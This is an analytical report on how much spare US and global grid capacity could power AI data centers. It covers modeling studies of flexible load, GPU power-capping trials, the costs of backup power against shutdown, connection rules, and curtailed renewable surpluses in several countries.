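Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing at Duke modeled the next decade under different assumptions about data-center growth and flexibility. Flexibility cut the construction of efficient new gas plants by 10–50 percent and saved the power system $40–150 billion in most scenarios, according to the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026). The 10 percent reduction came from data centers avoiding only the top 1 percent of peak hours. Moving computing work between regions saved more than delaying it. The Nicholas Institute describes the findings as illustrative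 of broad trends, so the dollar figures are less reliable than the general finding that flexibility saves money.

Khanal, Roh and colleagues modeled the PJM and South Korean power systems in *Shift or curtail?* (2026). In their realistic case, 30 percent of data-center load must always run, and 50 percent can wait up to a day or move to another site. The remaining 20 percent can be cut by up to 5 percent of its yearly energy use. In the model, PJM has 16.3 GW of data-center load in 2028, and this flexibility reduces the new gas capacity it needs from 14.1 GW to 9.7 GW and lowers total cost by about 6 percent.

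That saving of 4.4 GW is far smaller than the 18 GW of headroom that the Duke study finds in PJM. The main reason is that the Duke study lets the grid cut all of the new load when necessary, while Khanal and colleagues let it cut only a fifth and require most delayed or relocated work to run within a day. PJM would build 6.4 GW of gas plants even if all the data-center load could wait or move. On these figures, a gigawatt of partly flexible data-center load avoids about a quarter of a gigawatt of gas plants.

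Most of PJM's savings come from moving work out of Northern Virginia, largely to the Chicago area. By 2038, this helps PJM avoid nearly all of the 9 GW of new nuclear plants it would otherwise build, although it still builds the same amount of gas. Delaying work adds very little to the savings. Shortening the time allowed for catching up on delayed work from 24 hours to four changed the cost in PJM by less than 0.02 percent.

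Korea gains more from changing when data centers use power. In 2028, data centers that can delay work until daylight make another 0.5 GW of solar worth building. By 2038, shifting work to the middle of the day avoids 1.2 GW of gas plants and 0.3 GW of batteries, but lowers total costs by only about 1 percent.

Khanal and colleagues also tested how restrictions on cuts affect costs. They first allowed cuts of up to half the yearly energy used by PJM's interruptible load, then added restrictions. Capping the number of hours of cuts raised PJM's total costs in 2038 by about 4 percent. Limiting how fast the load could change, how long a cut could last and how soon another could follow added about 1 percent more. They criticize the Duke study for treating flexible load as a block that can be switched off without such limits.

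Making AI load flexible doesn't always reduce construction of new power plants. In *To Defer or To Shift?*, Chen and Zheng (2026) ran a small test grid with 14 connection points and varied the share of AI load that could move between them. With ample transmission, flexibility reduced investment in new plants by over 21 percent. When lines were congested, it sometimes increased investment. In one case investment rose by 7.1 percent while total costs fell by 3.5 percent, because movable load could use cheap power that the congested lines couldn't deliver elsewhere, so it became worthwhile to build more of that generation. On a larger model of the Western grid, they found almost no added benefit from delaying work by more than three hours. Neither model is detailed enough to forecast results in gigawatts.

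Delaying data centers' work can raise or lower emissions, depending on which power plants benefit. Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026), in *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions*, modeled data centers with this flexibility in Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the West. Delaying work flattens the demand left after wind and solar have supplied what they can. Emissions fall where wind and solar are plentiful, because data centers can use more of their output. They can rise where wind and solar are scarce, because the steadier demand can favor coal plants, which run better at steady output.

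The savings in that study are modest. MIT's *How data centers can better manage energy use* puts them at up to 5 percent in Texas, 4 percent in the Mid-Atlantic and 2 percent in the West. To achieve them, data centers would have to move more than 20 percent of their consumption out of peak hours, and sometimes closer to 50 percent. The MIT Climate Policy Center's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2026) raises the possibility that rewarding flexibility could prolong dependence on fossil fuels in some regions.

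Ross and Ewing are more optimistic about emissions. They think emissions could rise in the near term as existing fossil plants run more, but expect them to fall later as flexibility leads utilities to build fewer gas plants and more renewables. The later fall depends on what utilities build, so it doesn't apply to an AI company that relies on existing plants for the next few years.

### Which figure to use

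Which headroom figure a forecast of AI growth should use depends on how much curtailment it assumes. For data centers that run without any curtailment, the best national estimate is about 10 GW, though it could be higher if some regions have spare reserves. For data centers that can cut their power use to almost nothing for a few hours a year, 50 GW is a reasonable ceiling. To reach it, developers would have to build where the headroom is, and limited capacity on local lines could still stop many projects.

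The Duke figure of 98 GW is the amount of new load that would fit under past peaks if it were cut in about 177 hours a year. The figure is sound for that purpose, and the EPRI-led model broadly confirms it, but it is misleading to present it as load that could connect soon. The AI Energy Management Alliance, which Emerald AI, Google, Nvidia and others launched in September 2026, claims that flexible operation could fit roughly 100 GW on the existing US grid. Johnson and colleagues put the practical total at about half that, even with ideal siting. The 215 GW figure would require cuts in more than a fifth of all hours, so it has little relevance for a data center meant to run around the clock.

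Each of these amounts can be used only once. After new data centers use up the headroom, later ones will need new capacity or have to accept deeper and longer cuts. PJM's 18 GW of headroom is slightly more than the total data-center load Khanal and colleagues expect there in 2028, but less than a quarter of the 74.8 GW they expect in 2038.

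## Can AI data centers cut their demand when the grid needs it?

In field trials, AI computing clusters have cut their power use by a quarter or more for several hours by slowing less urgent work. But if existing US plants had to supply 50 GW of new load, most regions would need cuts of over 90 percent in at least one hour a year. An operator can cut that deeply only by shutting down almost completely or supplying its own power. A few hours of shutdown a year would cost less than backup equipment, but the rules that would give operators an earlier grid connection in return are mostly unfinished.

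### Ways to cut demand

Operators can cap the power each AI chip draws. The cap takes effect within seconds and slows the chip. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested caps on Nvidia A100 chips, which typically draw up to 400 W. Mild caps slowed the chips only a little, but deeper caps slowed them much more. Mid-range caps slowed training a model from scratch more than they slowed fine-tuning (adapting a trained model) or inference (running a model for users).

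Pausing a job saves more power than slowing it down. Training software regularly saves its progress as a checkpoint, so an operator can stop a job and resume it hours later with little lost work. The operator can also take some chips away from a job and let it continue on the rest. The largest training runs are less flexible, because thousands of chips work in step and the operator has to slow or stop them all together. Idle servers still draw some power.

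Inference can move to another site if that site has spare chips. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* with two 60 kW clusters of 80 Nvidia H100 chips each, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. They lowered the Ashburn cluster's power over 15 minutes and held it down for three hours by capping each chip at 375 W and taking some chips out of service. Software sent the displaced requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. But the requests came from a benchmarking program, and the extra load in Chicago was only about 5 percent of one cluster's capacity. Moving all the work of a 1 GW site would require nearly 1 GW of idle chips elsewhere.

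Cooling offers a smaller saving. An operator can chill water before a peak and run the cooling machines less during it, but chips running at full speed soon overheat without enough cooling.

Batteries and generators let a data center draw less from the grid without slowing its chips. Most data centers have batteries that run the equipment for a few minutes until generators start. An operator that uses these batteries to help the grid must keep enough charge for a blackout. Batteries built for grid support can last for hours, and generators can run for as long as their fuel and air permits allow.

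| Method | Possible cut in grid demand | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Capping chip power | Roughly 10–40% | Hours, with slower computing |
| Pausing training | Most of the training load | As long as the operator accepts the delay |
| Moving inference | Limited by spare chips elsewhere | Hours or longer |
| Easing cooling | Part of the cooling load | Minutes, or hours with stored cold water |
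| Existing backup batteries | Up to the whole site | Minutes |
| Purpose-built batteries | Up to the whole site | Usually 2–8 hours |
| On-site generators | Up to the whole site | Hours or days, subject to fuel and permits |

These ranges are approximate, and the methods overlap. Khanal and colleagues cite measurements in which the flexibility of typical training and inference work was 18–55 percent of its average power use.

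### The field trials

The best-known trial took place in May 2025 at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, and the results later appeared in *Nature Energy*. Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for controlling data-center power, ran the trial with Oracle, Nvidia, the local utility Salt River Project and EPRI. The cluster had 256 A100 chips, which together draw about 100 kW at their typical maximum.

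On two days when local electricity demand was near its daily peak, the software cut the cluster's power by 25 percent and held it there for three hours. Both times, it met the utilities' requirements to ramp down and up over 15 minutes and to avoid a surge afterward. The team also re-enacted a 2020 emergency in California, cutting power by 15 percent and then by another 10 percentage points. In total, Colangelo and colleagues ran 33 experiments of three to six hours, and they report that every one met its power target without slowing the work beyond the set limits.

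Those limits came from four classes of job. The software couldn't slow jobs in the strictest class at all, but it could slow the others by an average of up to 10, 25 or 50 percent over three to six hours. The four mixes of jobs in the trial allowed an overall slowdown of only about 25–38 percent. A 90 percent cut lasting three hours would have averaged 45 percent over six hours, which is more than any of the mixes allowed.

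A later trial in London was more demanding. It used a 130 kW cluster with 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips at a site owned by the cloud company Nebius. Over five days, EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests containing more than 200 separate power targets, some without warning. The software didn't know in advance when jobs would start or finish. Williams and colleagues report that it met every target:

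- In a simulated power-plant failure, it cut demand by about 30 percent within 40 seconds.
- In other tests, it cut demand by 40 percent in about a minute.
- For longer shortages, it held cuts of 10–40 percent for two to ten hours, while the most urgent jobs kept nearly their full speed.

The power control in these trials is convincing, but the clusters were tiny. A 1 GW site is more than 7,000 times the size of the London cluster. Both trials also ran many small jobs at once, so the software could pause some and protect others, which it couldn't do at a site devoted to one huge training run. The London jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch inference, so no users were waiting for answers. Most of the people who reported the results work for Emerald AI or its partners.

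National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* claims that the more than 6 GW of data centers Britain expects by 2030 could cut their demand by over 2 GW when the grid needs it. This extrapolates from the London trial and assumes that nearly all of those data centers could cut their demand as deeply as the test cluster did.

CPower (2026), a company that pays electricity users to reduce demand, reported a much larger cut. It said a cluster of Nvidia B200 servers used up to 75 percent less electricity while still meeting its service commitments. CPower did not say how large the cluster was or how long the cut lasted, so this is weak evidence that a large site could do the same.

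Larger tests are coming. The Phoenix trial was part of DCFlex, a research program that EPRI launched in October 2024. By February 2026, EPRI had announced nine demonstration sites in the United States and Europe (EPRI 2026). In Manassas, Virginia, developers are building flexibility into a commercial-scale data center from the start. One site in Texas is testing how to control computing and cooling together, and another, in Dallas, is comparing renewable diesel with ordinary diesel in backup generators.

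### Are cuts of 25 percent deep enough?

In a Duke study, the power cuts needed for 98 GW of new load average 25 percent, but the worst hour needs a complete shutdown. Colangelo and colleagues misread this study, which they rely on when they write that data centers could make up to 100 GW available on the US grid by cutting their power use by roughly 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year.

A 1 GW data center that can cut its demand by only 25 percent still draws 750 MW at the peak. With a 15 percent reserve margin, planners need about 860 MW of dependable capacity to serve it, compared with 1,150 MW if it can't cut at all.

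Slowing the work would still be enough in many of the hours when data centers need to cut demand. In the model by Johnson and colleagues, adding 50 GW of load in the best regions requires cuts in 16 hours a year, and a cut of 25 percent or less is enough in nine of them. Adding 100 GW requires cuts in 146 hours, and 66 of those need a cut of more than 25 percent.

An operator could therefore slow its computing in the milder hours. In the remaining hours, it would have to either lose the computing or pay for backup.

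### The cost of lost computing and of backup

Based on Epoch AI's estimate of full yearly costs, shutting down a 1 GW site for an hour wastes about $970,000 in buildings, chips and other costs. This excludes about $50,000 of electricity that the operator doesn't have to buy. If the site would have been serving customers who go elsewhere, the lost revenue is about $5.7 million an hour, using Anthropic's estimated revenue of $50 million per megawatt a year. The lower figure suits training better, because a shutdown delays a training run but doesn't lose sales.

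If the site follows the average pattern for 50 GW of new load, it slows by 25 percent for nine hours a year and shuts down completely for seven, losing the equivalent of about nine full hours of computing. This wastes $9 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of the site's budget, and loses $53 million in revenue if the site serves customers.

Backup that covers the whole site costs more. Assume that diesel or gas engines cost $1,000 per kilowatt installed and batteries $250 per kilowatt-hour, with 8 percent interest. Engines for 1 GW would then cost about $102 million a year over 20 years, before fuel at around $300 per MWh. A battery that could supply 1 GW for four hours would cost about $117 million a year over 15 years, and one that lasted eight hours would cost $234 million. (Cooling would add perhaps a fifth to all these figures.)

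| Computing at risk each year | Wasted costs if the site shuts down | Lost revenue if the site shuts down | Engines and fuel | Eight-hour battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, or 9 full hours | $8.5 million | $50 million | $104 million | $234 million |
| 0.5%, or 44 full hours | $43 million | $250 million | $115 million | Too short for the longest cuts |
| 2%, or 175 full hours | $170 million | $1 billion | $154 million | Probably too short |

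For a training site, installing new engines is cheaper than shutting down only if the site would otherwise lose the equivalent of about 150 full hours of operation a year. The threshold is about 19 hours for a site that earns Anthropic's revenue. Both kinds of site would do better to shut down if 50 GW of load were well placed, but engines would be the better choice in the South Atlantic, where the announced projects would lose 2 percent of their energy to cuts.

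These comparisons leave out some drawbacks of stopping. Restarting thousands of servers takes time and exposes faulty parts, and a cloud company that promised uninterrupted service may owe its customers compensation. The operator must also sign its contract before it knows how often the grid will need cuts. If the utility demands the right to cut power for 200 hours a year, the operator may buy backup power even though it expects to be cut off for only ten.

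A data center that already has generators for blackouts can run them instead of idling its computers. It has already paid for the engines, so running them for an hour costs about $300,000 in fuel, less than a third of what idling would waste. Air-quality rules can prevent this, because US permits commonly limit how often emergency generators run when there is no blackout. Neighbors may also object to hundreds of diesel engines starting on the hottest afternoon of the year.

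### Backup moves equipment behind the meter

When data centers bring their own backup, the grid needs fewer new power plants, but the data centers need engines, turbines or batteries with nearly the same total capacity as the plants avoided. If 50 GW of new data center load had to cut its grid demand by 90 percent or more without shutting down, operators would have to install at least 45 GW of backup behind the meter. Serving the same load as firm demand would take about 58 GW of dependable grid capacity, including the reserve margin. Backup would therefore reduce the total equipment needed by at most about 13 GW, and by less if operators bought spare engines in case some failed to start.

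This equipment would also sit idle almost all year. Engines that cost $102 million a year and run for only nine hours produce power at over $11,000 per MWh, far more than the $970 that computing costs per MWh. Grid power plants can serve many customers at different times, but backup behind the meter usually serves only one.

Johnson and colleagues warn of competition for scarce equipment. This competition is greatest for gas turbines, which both utilities and data-center developers want. It is smaller for diesel engines and batteries, which are mostly made in other factories. Diesel generators that a developer would have bought anyway for blackouts don't add to demand for equipment.

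Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield report that a new data center in the United States or Europe can wait more than five years for a grid connection, and that the delay has led some to get their everyday power wholly or partly from local networks with their own generators. These sites rely on new generation instead of the grid's spare capacity in off-peak hours.

### Google's agreements with utilities

By March 2026, Google had included demand response (cutting power use at a utility's request) in long-term contracts with five US utilities: Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Together, the contracts let the utilities request up to 1 GW of cuts at peak times, according to CNA's *Google expands utility deals to curb data‑center power use during peak demand*.

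Google makes the cuts by limiting or delaying machine-learning work. Its head of advanced energy, Michael Terrell, wrote that this will be possible only at certain locations and that any data center's flexibility is limited (Terrell, in *Google Signs Deal for Demand Response Capacity for Data Centers*). He didn't give the sites' total load, so the 1 GW could be a small share of the load at several large campuses or a large share at a few.

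Google also pays other electricity users to cut their demand. In June 2026 it agreed to fund a 100 MW virtual power plant (a group of ordinary electricity customers who reduce or shift their use together) in PJM. *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM* (Lutz, 2026) reports that the company's head of data-center energy said this is often faster and cheaper than making its own data centers flexible. In October Google made a 1 GW deal with Voltus, a company that organizes such groups. *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that the deal would add nearly 3 percent to North America's existing virtual power plant capacity.

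This preference is consistent with the cost of idle chips. A shop or warehouse that turns down its air conditioning for an hour loses far less than $970 for each MWh it saves. The 50 GW estimate doesn't include such customers, so paying them to reduce demand could create more headroom, provided they are on the same part of the grid and cut their use when asked.

### Terms for connecting sooner

Utility payments alone give AI operators little reason to cut demand. The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that electricity is such a small part of an AI data center's costs that discounts hardly matter to its owner, but connecting to the grid sooner matters a great deal. Texas caps wholesale power prices at $5,000 per MWh, so even the maximum price might not persuade a company that earns $5,700 per MWh to switch off.

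Data centers could accept non-firm service, which doesn't guarantee power at peaks, in return for an earlier grid connection. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that developers and utilities had begun negotiating such deals by June 2026 but still lacked common operating guidelines.

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new loads of 75 MW or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely, and to cut their demand in emergencies. The state began implementing the law in 2026. A data center that meets these requirements does not automatically gain the right to connect earlier. Emergency cuts are also a narrower commitment than the routine cuts at peak demand that headroom estimates assume.

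In 2025 SPP, the Great Plains grid operator, drafted a conditional service for large loads that is closer to what developers want. A data center could connect before the grid had firm capacity for it, but would have to accept power cuts until then. This suits data center operators that can tolerate interruptions for a few years but want firm power eventually.

In PJM, the proposed changes would let loads of 50 MW or more connect on non-firm terms if they agree to cuts when the grid is constrained. PJM earlier considered making non-firm service mandatory for some new loads, and data-center companies objected. Khanal and colleagues say the current proposals are still contested and that data centers may prefer to install generators to keep firm service for their computing.

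National rules are also unsettled. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, is considering a Department of Energy proposal on how large loads should connect. One idea in the case, which began in October 2025 as docket RM26-4, is to offer faster studies to loads that accept curtailment. Williams and colleagues note that a separate FERC order in December 2025 led some grid operators to revise their terms for non-firm transmission, which may let some data centers apply for it.

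In June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their terms for large loads and to develop new transmission services for flexible ones. PJM and SPP are among the six, but most of Texas is outside FERC's authority. The order creates an opportunity for flexible data centers but does not yet connect them to the grid. In their late-2026 paper, Johnson and colleagues still describe such proposals as under active consideration.

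The AI Energy Management Alliance is lobbying for these changes. It has 20 members, including Anthropic and several power companies, and is a relaunch of a largely inactive group from 2014, according to Harder (2026), in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*. (Tyler Norris, who led the Duke study, now works on energy markets at Google, one of the alliance's founders.)

The alliance wants regulators to set each data center's duties before it connects, including how fast it must respond and for how long. It also wants standard ways to measure performance (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance to Advance Flexible AI*). One duty is to stay connected through brief disturbances. If many data centers switch to batteries at once, the grid suddenly has too much power and becomes unstable, so an uncontrolled cut in demand can do as much harm as no cut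 at all.

Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told Harder that data centers should qualify for faster or larger connections only if their cuts are "verifiable and enforceable." That condition is essential because a utility that skips building a power plant when a data center promises to switch off may have to black out other customers if the data center stays on. Engadget's *NVIDIA and Google's new coalition* describes the alliance as a lobbying arm for big technology companies that does little about pollution or noise.

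### Has flexibility brought any large site an earlier connection?

There is no well-documented case of a large AI site connecting to the grid months sooner because it agreed to curtailment. Google's contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE come closest. Terrell writes that they help new data centers connect "more rapidly", but he names no site and gives no dates. Nobody outside the companies can work out the time saved without knowing when the utility would have offered firm service.

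The published evidence for large savings comes from models. Khanal and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues of a 2 GW data center on a synthetic version of the Texas grid. Choosing sites that planners had already approved for particular patterns of flexible demand cut connection time from years to months and raised the number of workable sites by up to 21 percent. The study assumes that planners have already approved sites in this way, but few have.

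Flexibility may save little time where a local line is the bottleneck. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (Fatima and Li, 2026) models a small local network that could carry about 10.5 MW of computing at one constrained point. Shifting the data center's work and using its batteries raised that by only 2–5 percent. Utility measures, almost entirely switching power onto different lines, raised it by 42–45 percent. These percentages don't apply to gigawatt sites, which are served by far larger networks, but a developer with a local bottleneck may gain more from the utility rerouting power than from making its own demand flexible.

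CoinShares estimates that AI earns $1.5 million in yearly profit per megawatt, which implies about $125 million a month for a 1 GW site. Opening even one month earlier would therefore pay for more than a year of engine backup, or for more than a decade of lost training at the few hours a year that 50 GW of well-placed load would require.

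## Where is there surplus electricity, and can AI data centers use it?

Brazil, Texas and California together wasted about 51 TWh of wind and solar output in 2025, an average of 5.8 GW. AI operators can use little of it, because it comes in bursts and their chips have to run nearly all year to pay for themselves. Reliable plants that lack customers would suit them much better. China has many such plants, but US export controls limit the chips that can go there. Several regions once known for cheap spare hydropower have little left.

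### Wasted output and plants without customers

Surplus electricity can mean curtailed wind, solar or hydro output, or idle capacity at plants that could run at any hour, including the peak, if they had a buyer. Only the idle capacity can support a firm contract, because curtailed output is available only in some hours.

Suppose a region wastes 5 TWh of electricity a year, or 0.57 GW on average. If all the waste falls in 2,000 hours, it could power 2.5 GW of data centers for those hours, or 23 percent of the year. Epoch AI estimates that data centers cost $8.5 million per megawatt a year, so 2.5 GW would cost about $21 billion a year, of which $16 billion would pay for the 77 percent of the time they sit idle. The free electricity would be worth only $250 million a year at $50 per MWh.

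A 570 MW data center that ran all year would be more sensible, but it would get only 23 percent of its energy from the surplus. Other plants would have to supply the rest, including at the peak. Batteries can store surplus power from noon until the evening, but not from April until December.

### California and Texas

California's main grid wasted 3.8 TWh of wind and solar output in 2025, based on the sum of the monthly totals in *Key Statistics* (2026), a bulletin from the grid's operator, CAISO. The 2024 total was 3.4 TWh, 93 percent of it solar, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Batteries, Power Sharing Struggle with California's Green Energy Growth*. CAISO recorded 4.8 TWh in the first seven months of 2026 alone.

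The surplus is extremely seasonal. It averaged 36 MW in January 2026 and 2 GW in April. On May 30, wasted solar output briefly approached 10 GW, according to *Coping with Curtailment*, a blog post by the consultancy Energy GPS. By early July, the surplus had dropped to about 8,500 MWh a day, an average of 350 MW, as people turned on their air conditioning. Energy GPS's *Curtailment Cool Off* (2026) describes the spring as the outlier. A data center that relied on April's surplus would have had almost no surplus power in January.

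Daytime power in Southern California averaged only $2.80 per MWh in May, according to S&P Global's *CAISO sets wind, solar peak records on increased capacity, favorable weather* (2026). But a few months of nearly free power would hardly affect an AI data center's budget.

Location also limits which data centers can use surplus electricity. About 80 percent of the output California wasted between January and late May 2025 was behind congested local lines, according to CAISO's *Wind Solar Real-Time Dispatch Curtailment Report* (2025). A data center on the other side of those lines can't use that power and has to draw on other plants.

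Texas wasted more electricity, at 9.8 TWh in 2025, or 1.1 GW on average. That is about a fifth of the 45 TWh the state's data centers used, according to S&P Global's *Renewable energy curtailment offers a surplus opportunity for Texas data centers* (2026). The monthly waste was 1.9 TWh in March but only 0.145 TWh in August, when Texans need the most power. Much of the surplus is in West Texas and the Panhandle, which have more wind and solar power than the lines to the eastern cities can carry.

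The most direct way to use surplus electricity is to build next to a wind or solar farm and connect behind the meter. The developer Soluna has done this in Texas, where its 166 MW Kati site sits beside a 273 MW wind farm. Kati mines cryptocurrency, which suits an intermittent power supply. S&P Global thinks AI training could in theory vary with wind and solar output too, but expects AI companies to want the grid as backup because they have spent so much on chips. It also warns that a new transmission line could relieve the congestion and leave a data center without the surplus it was built to use.

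The announced projects would need far more power than the surplus could supply. By December 2025, Texas had received requests to connect about 226 GW of large loads, 73 percent of it for data centers (Wang 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). The data center requests total about 165 GW, while the state's existing data centers drew about 5 GW on average. Developers will never build most of the requested projects, and those they do build will rely mainly on ordinary grid power and new plants.

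### Brazil

Brazil has the largest measured surplus of the three. It wasted an average of 4,248 MW in 2025, or 20.7 percent of what its large wind and solar plants could have produced, according to BNamericas' *Brazil curtailment expected to remain elevated through 2027* (2026). Its data centers draw far less, an average of 304 MW in 2026, according to Canal Solar's *Brazil already has 22 requests for data centers with signed contracts*.

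The waste has continued this year, reaching 19.5 percent of potential output from January to July and 28.9 percent in the first 23 days of August, S&P Global reports. A consultant quoted by BNamericas expects it to ease gradually from 2027, as demand grows and companies add batteries and transmission lines. The national grid operator, ONS, is more pessimistic. It expects curtailment to reach 40 GW by 2030, according to ESS News' *Brazilian grid operator sees 40 GW of renewable curtailment by 2030* (2026). That figure is presumably for the worst moments, since ONS expects only about 60 GW of large wind and solar plants by then.

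Two-thirds of the electricity Brazil wasted between January and May 2026 was wasted because the whole country had more power than it needed, and the rest because of grid stability limits or lines out of service. New demand in São Paulo could therefore use some of the surplus too, whereas most of California's surplus can be used only behind a particular grid bottleneck.

Brazil's surplus is still not available around the clock, because the country can waste power at noon and run short that evening. In March 2026 the government contracted 19 GW of capacity, mostly from new gas plants, to cover peak hours when solar power is unavailable.

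The best-known attempt to build near the surplus is TikTok's data center at Pecém, a port in the northeastern state of Ceará. *Projetos de R$ 128 bi em hidrogênio verde e data center* (Dyniewicz, 2025) reported that ONS at first refused to connect it, saying the load could destabilize the grid. Large hydrogen projects also had trouble getting connected. ONS originally offered them service only from 2032, according to *Ata de reunião com o ONS* (ABIHV, 2025), the minutes of a meeting between Brazil's green-hydrogen association and the operator. ONS later proposed to make room for about 3 GW sooner by installing equipment that steadies the grid.

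The data center eventually got permission for 300 MW, and construction began in January 2026. Its developer, Omnia, told Diário do Nordeste that the first part should open in July 2027 and the whole phase should take 38–40 months (*Data center do TikTok no Ceará começa a operar em 2027*, 2026). About 200 of the 300 MW will reach the computing equipment. Omnia said at the time that later phases had no investor, but by July 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was planning as much as 900 MW, according to Exame's *Maior data center da América Latina será construído pela ByteDance no Ceará* (2026).

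ByteDance has also signed a 20-year wind contract, but the data center will need power from other plants on windless nights. The project may not go ahead, because federal prosecutors and public defenders sued in September to stop it (Diário do Nordeste's *MPF e DPU protocolam na Justiça ação contra data center do TikTok* (2026)).

ONS expects Brazil's data-center load to average 3,457 MW in 2030, assuming half of the projects with a favorable connection opinion go ahead, according to The Brazilian Report's *Can Brazil's grid handle the data centers?* Projects with signed contracts would add only 2,248 MW. Many developers prefer the south. CCEE, Brazil's power-trading chamber, lists requests for about 3 GW in São Paulo and 1.8 GW for a single project in Rio Grande do Sul. That project might grow to 5 GW, equal to the state's entire current load.

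### China's western provinces

China is the only country with a national policy of moving computing to surplus power. Its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" program began in 2022, and its energy plan for 2026–2030 aims to connect computing loads directly to clean power. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) reports that the largest clusters of data centers are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and that more may follow in Qinghai and Xinjiang. These regions waste the highest shares of their wind and solar output.

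China's wind and solar plants produced roughly 2,300 TWh in 2025. If grids wasted about 5 percent of what those plants could have produced, close to the national rate, the surplus was around 120 TWh, or 14 GW on average. That is more than twice the combined surplus of Brazil, Texas and California, but it is no more reliable. A data center in western China still needs coal plants, storage or imports from another province when the wind drops.

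*China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues) counts 32 GW of Chinese data centers at the end of 2025 and forecasts another 28 GW by 2030. Goldman Sachs puts current capacity at about 30 GW. These totals include ordinary computing as well as AI, and most of western China's share is not reported separately.

### Does China's spare capacity remove its power constraint?

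Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centers are likely to need, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in* (2025). This forecast is the usual basis for the claim that China has no power problem in AI.

Much of the 400 GW would be needed as an ordinary reserve. Interactive Brokers' repost of Goldman's analysis puts the 400 GW at 25 percent of China's peak summer demand, which implies a peak of 1,600 GW. Grids usually aim for a reserve margin of at least 15 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). Keeping that margin would take 240 GW and leave 160 GW for new customers.

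Even 1,600 GW looks low for 2030, because China's demand passed 1,500 GW in the summer of 2025. With growth of 4 percent a year, the peak would be about 1,840 GW. If the 400 GW of spare capacity stayed the same, a 15 percent margin would leave about 125 GW. (If Goldman has already subtracted the reserve, the full 400 GW is available.)

Even the lowest of these figures is more than four times the 28 GW of data centers that Selvaraju and colleagues expect China to add. They expect all Chinese data centers to use 289 TWh in 2030, an average of 33 GW and only 2.3 percent of the country's electricity. So the claim is probably right for the country as a whole, at least until 2030. It is weaker for individual provinces. Yunnan's smelters, for example, ran short of power when the rains failed in 2022.

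But the 400 GW forecast depends on China continuing to build solar, coal, gas and nuclear plants very quickly. Much of China's advantage therefore comes from how fast it can build, and the forecast isn't evidence that diverting existing electricity could power AI growth on that scale.

In China, chips and money are tighter constraints than electricity. The largest US technology companies outspent the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by roughly eight to one, according to a Goldman estimate that Ma cites. He suggests that part of the gap may be because Chinese companies also use state-backed data centers. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, so a Chinese company with plenty of electricity may have too few chips to use it. A US company can't simply move its own chips there either.

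### Northern hydropower and Paraguay

Northern Sweden and northern Norway produce roughly 50–60 TWh a year more electricity than they use, or about 6 GW on average. Most of their electricity comes from dams, which makes it more dependable than solar, although northern Sweden also has a lot of wind. Almost all of the surplus already flows south to other Swedish and Norwegian users and to Finland, so a data center in the north takes power away from them and probably raises their prices.

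In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data center near Narvik, in northern Norway, with the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker. It was to start at 230 MW and might grow by another 290 MW. Aker had already secured grid capacity for the first 230 MW, which helps explain the choice of site. A company without such a reservation may be unable to get capacity on the local grid, even where power is cheap.

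Iceland used to advertise spare geothermal and hydropower to data centers, but it has little left. The country generates about 20 TWh a year, an average of 2.3 GW, and aluminum smelters use around two-thirds of it. Landsvirkjun, the national power company, cut supplies to large users in several recent winters because its reservoirs were low. Data centers, including bitcoin mines, draw on the order of 100 MW. A large AI campus would need new power plants or the electricity that a smelter now uses.

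Quebec has changed even more. A decade ago Hydro-Québec was looking for buyers for surplus power, and in 2018 bitcoin miners applied for far more than it could offer. Since 2023 the provincial government has had to approve any new connection of 5 MW or more. In its first large allocation that year, it chose 11 industrial projects totaling 956 MW, many in batteries and low-carbon manufacturing, out of more than 20 GW requested. Quebec still exports power, but it now expects to need much more generation at home.

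Paraguay is a better example of dependable plants with too few local customers. It owns half of two huge dams on its borders, Itaipú with Brazil and Yacyretá with Argentina. Its share of those dams, plus a smaller domestic one, gives it about 8.8 GW of capacity, while national demand peaks at around 5 GW. Brazil and Argentina buy most of what Paraguay doesn't use. Bitcoin miners already take several hundred megawatts, and rising household demand could use up the rest of the surplus around 2030. Paraguay also has weak distribution lines and few fiber routes, and its announced AI projects are at an early stage.

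### The Gulf states and Pakistan

In the Gulf, power plants built for summer air conditioning stand partly idle in winter. The United Arab Emirates also has 5.6 GW of nuclear capacity that runs all year. This leaves plenty of spare capacity in the cool months but much less in July and August, when data centers also need the most power for cooling.

The planned AI sites are too large to depend on that seasonal surplus. A campus in Abu Dhabi is meant to reach 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE, whose first 200 MW was due in 2026. The developers plan to power the campus with gas, nuclear and new solar plants, so much of its electricity would come from new construction. This year's war with Iran has also made it riskier to concentrate expensive chips in the region.

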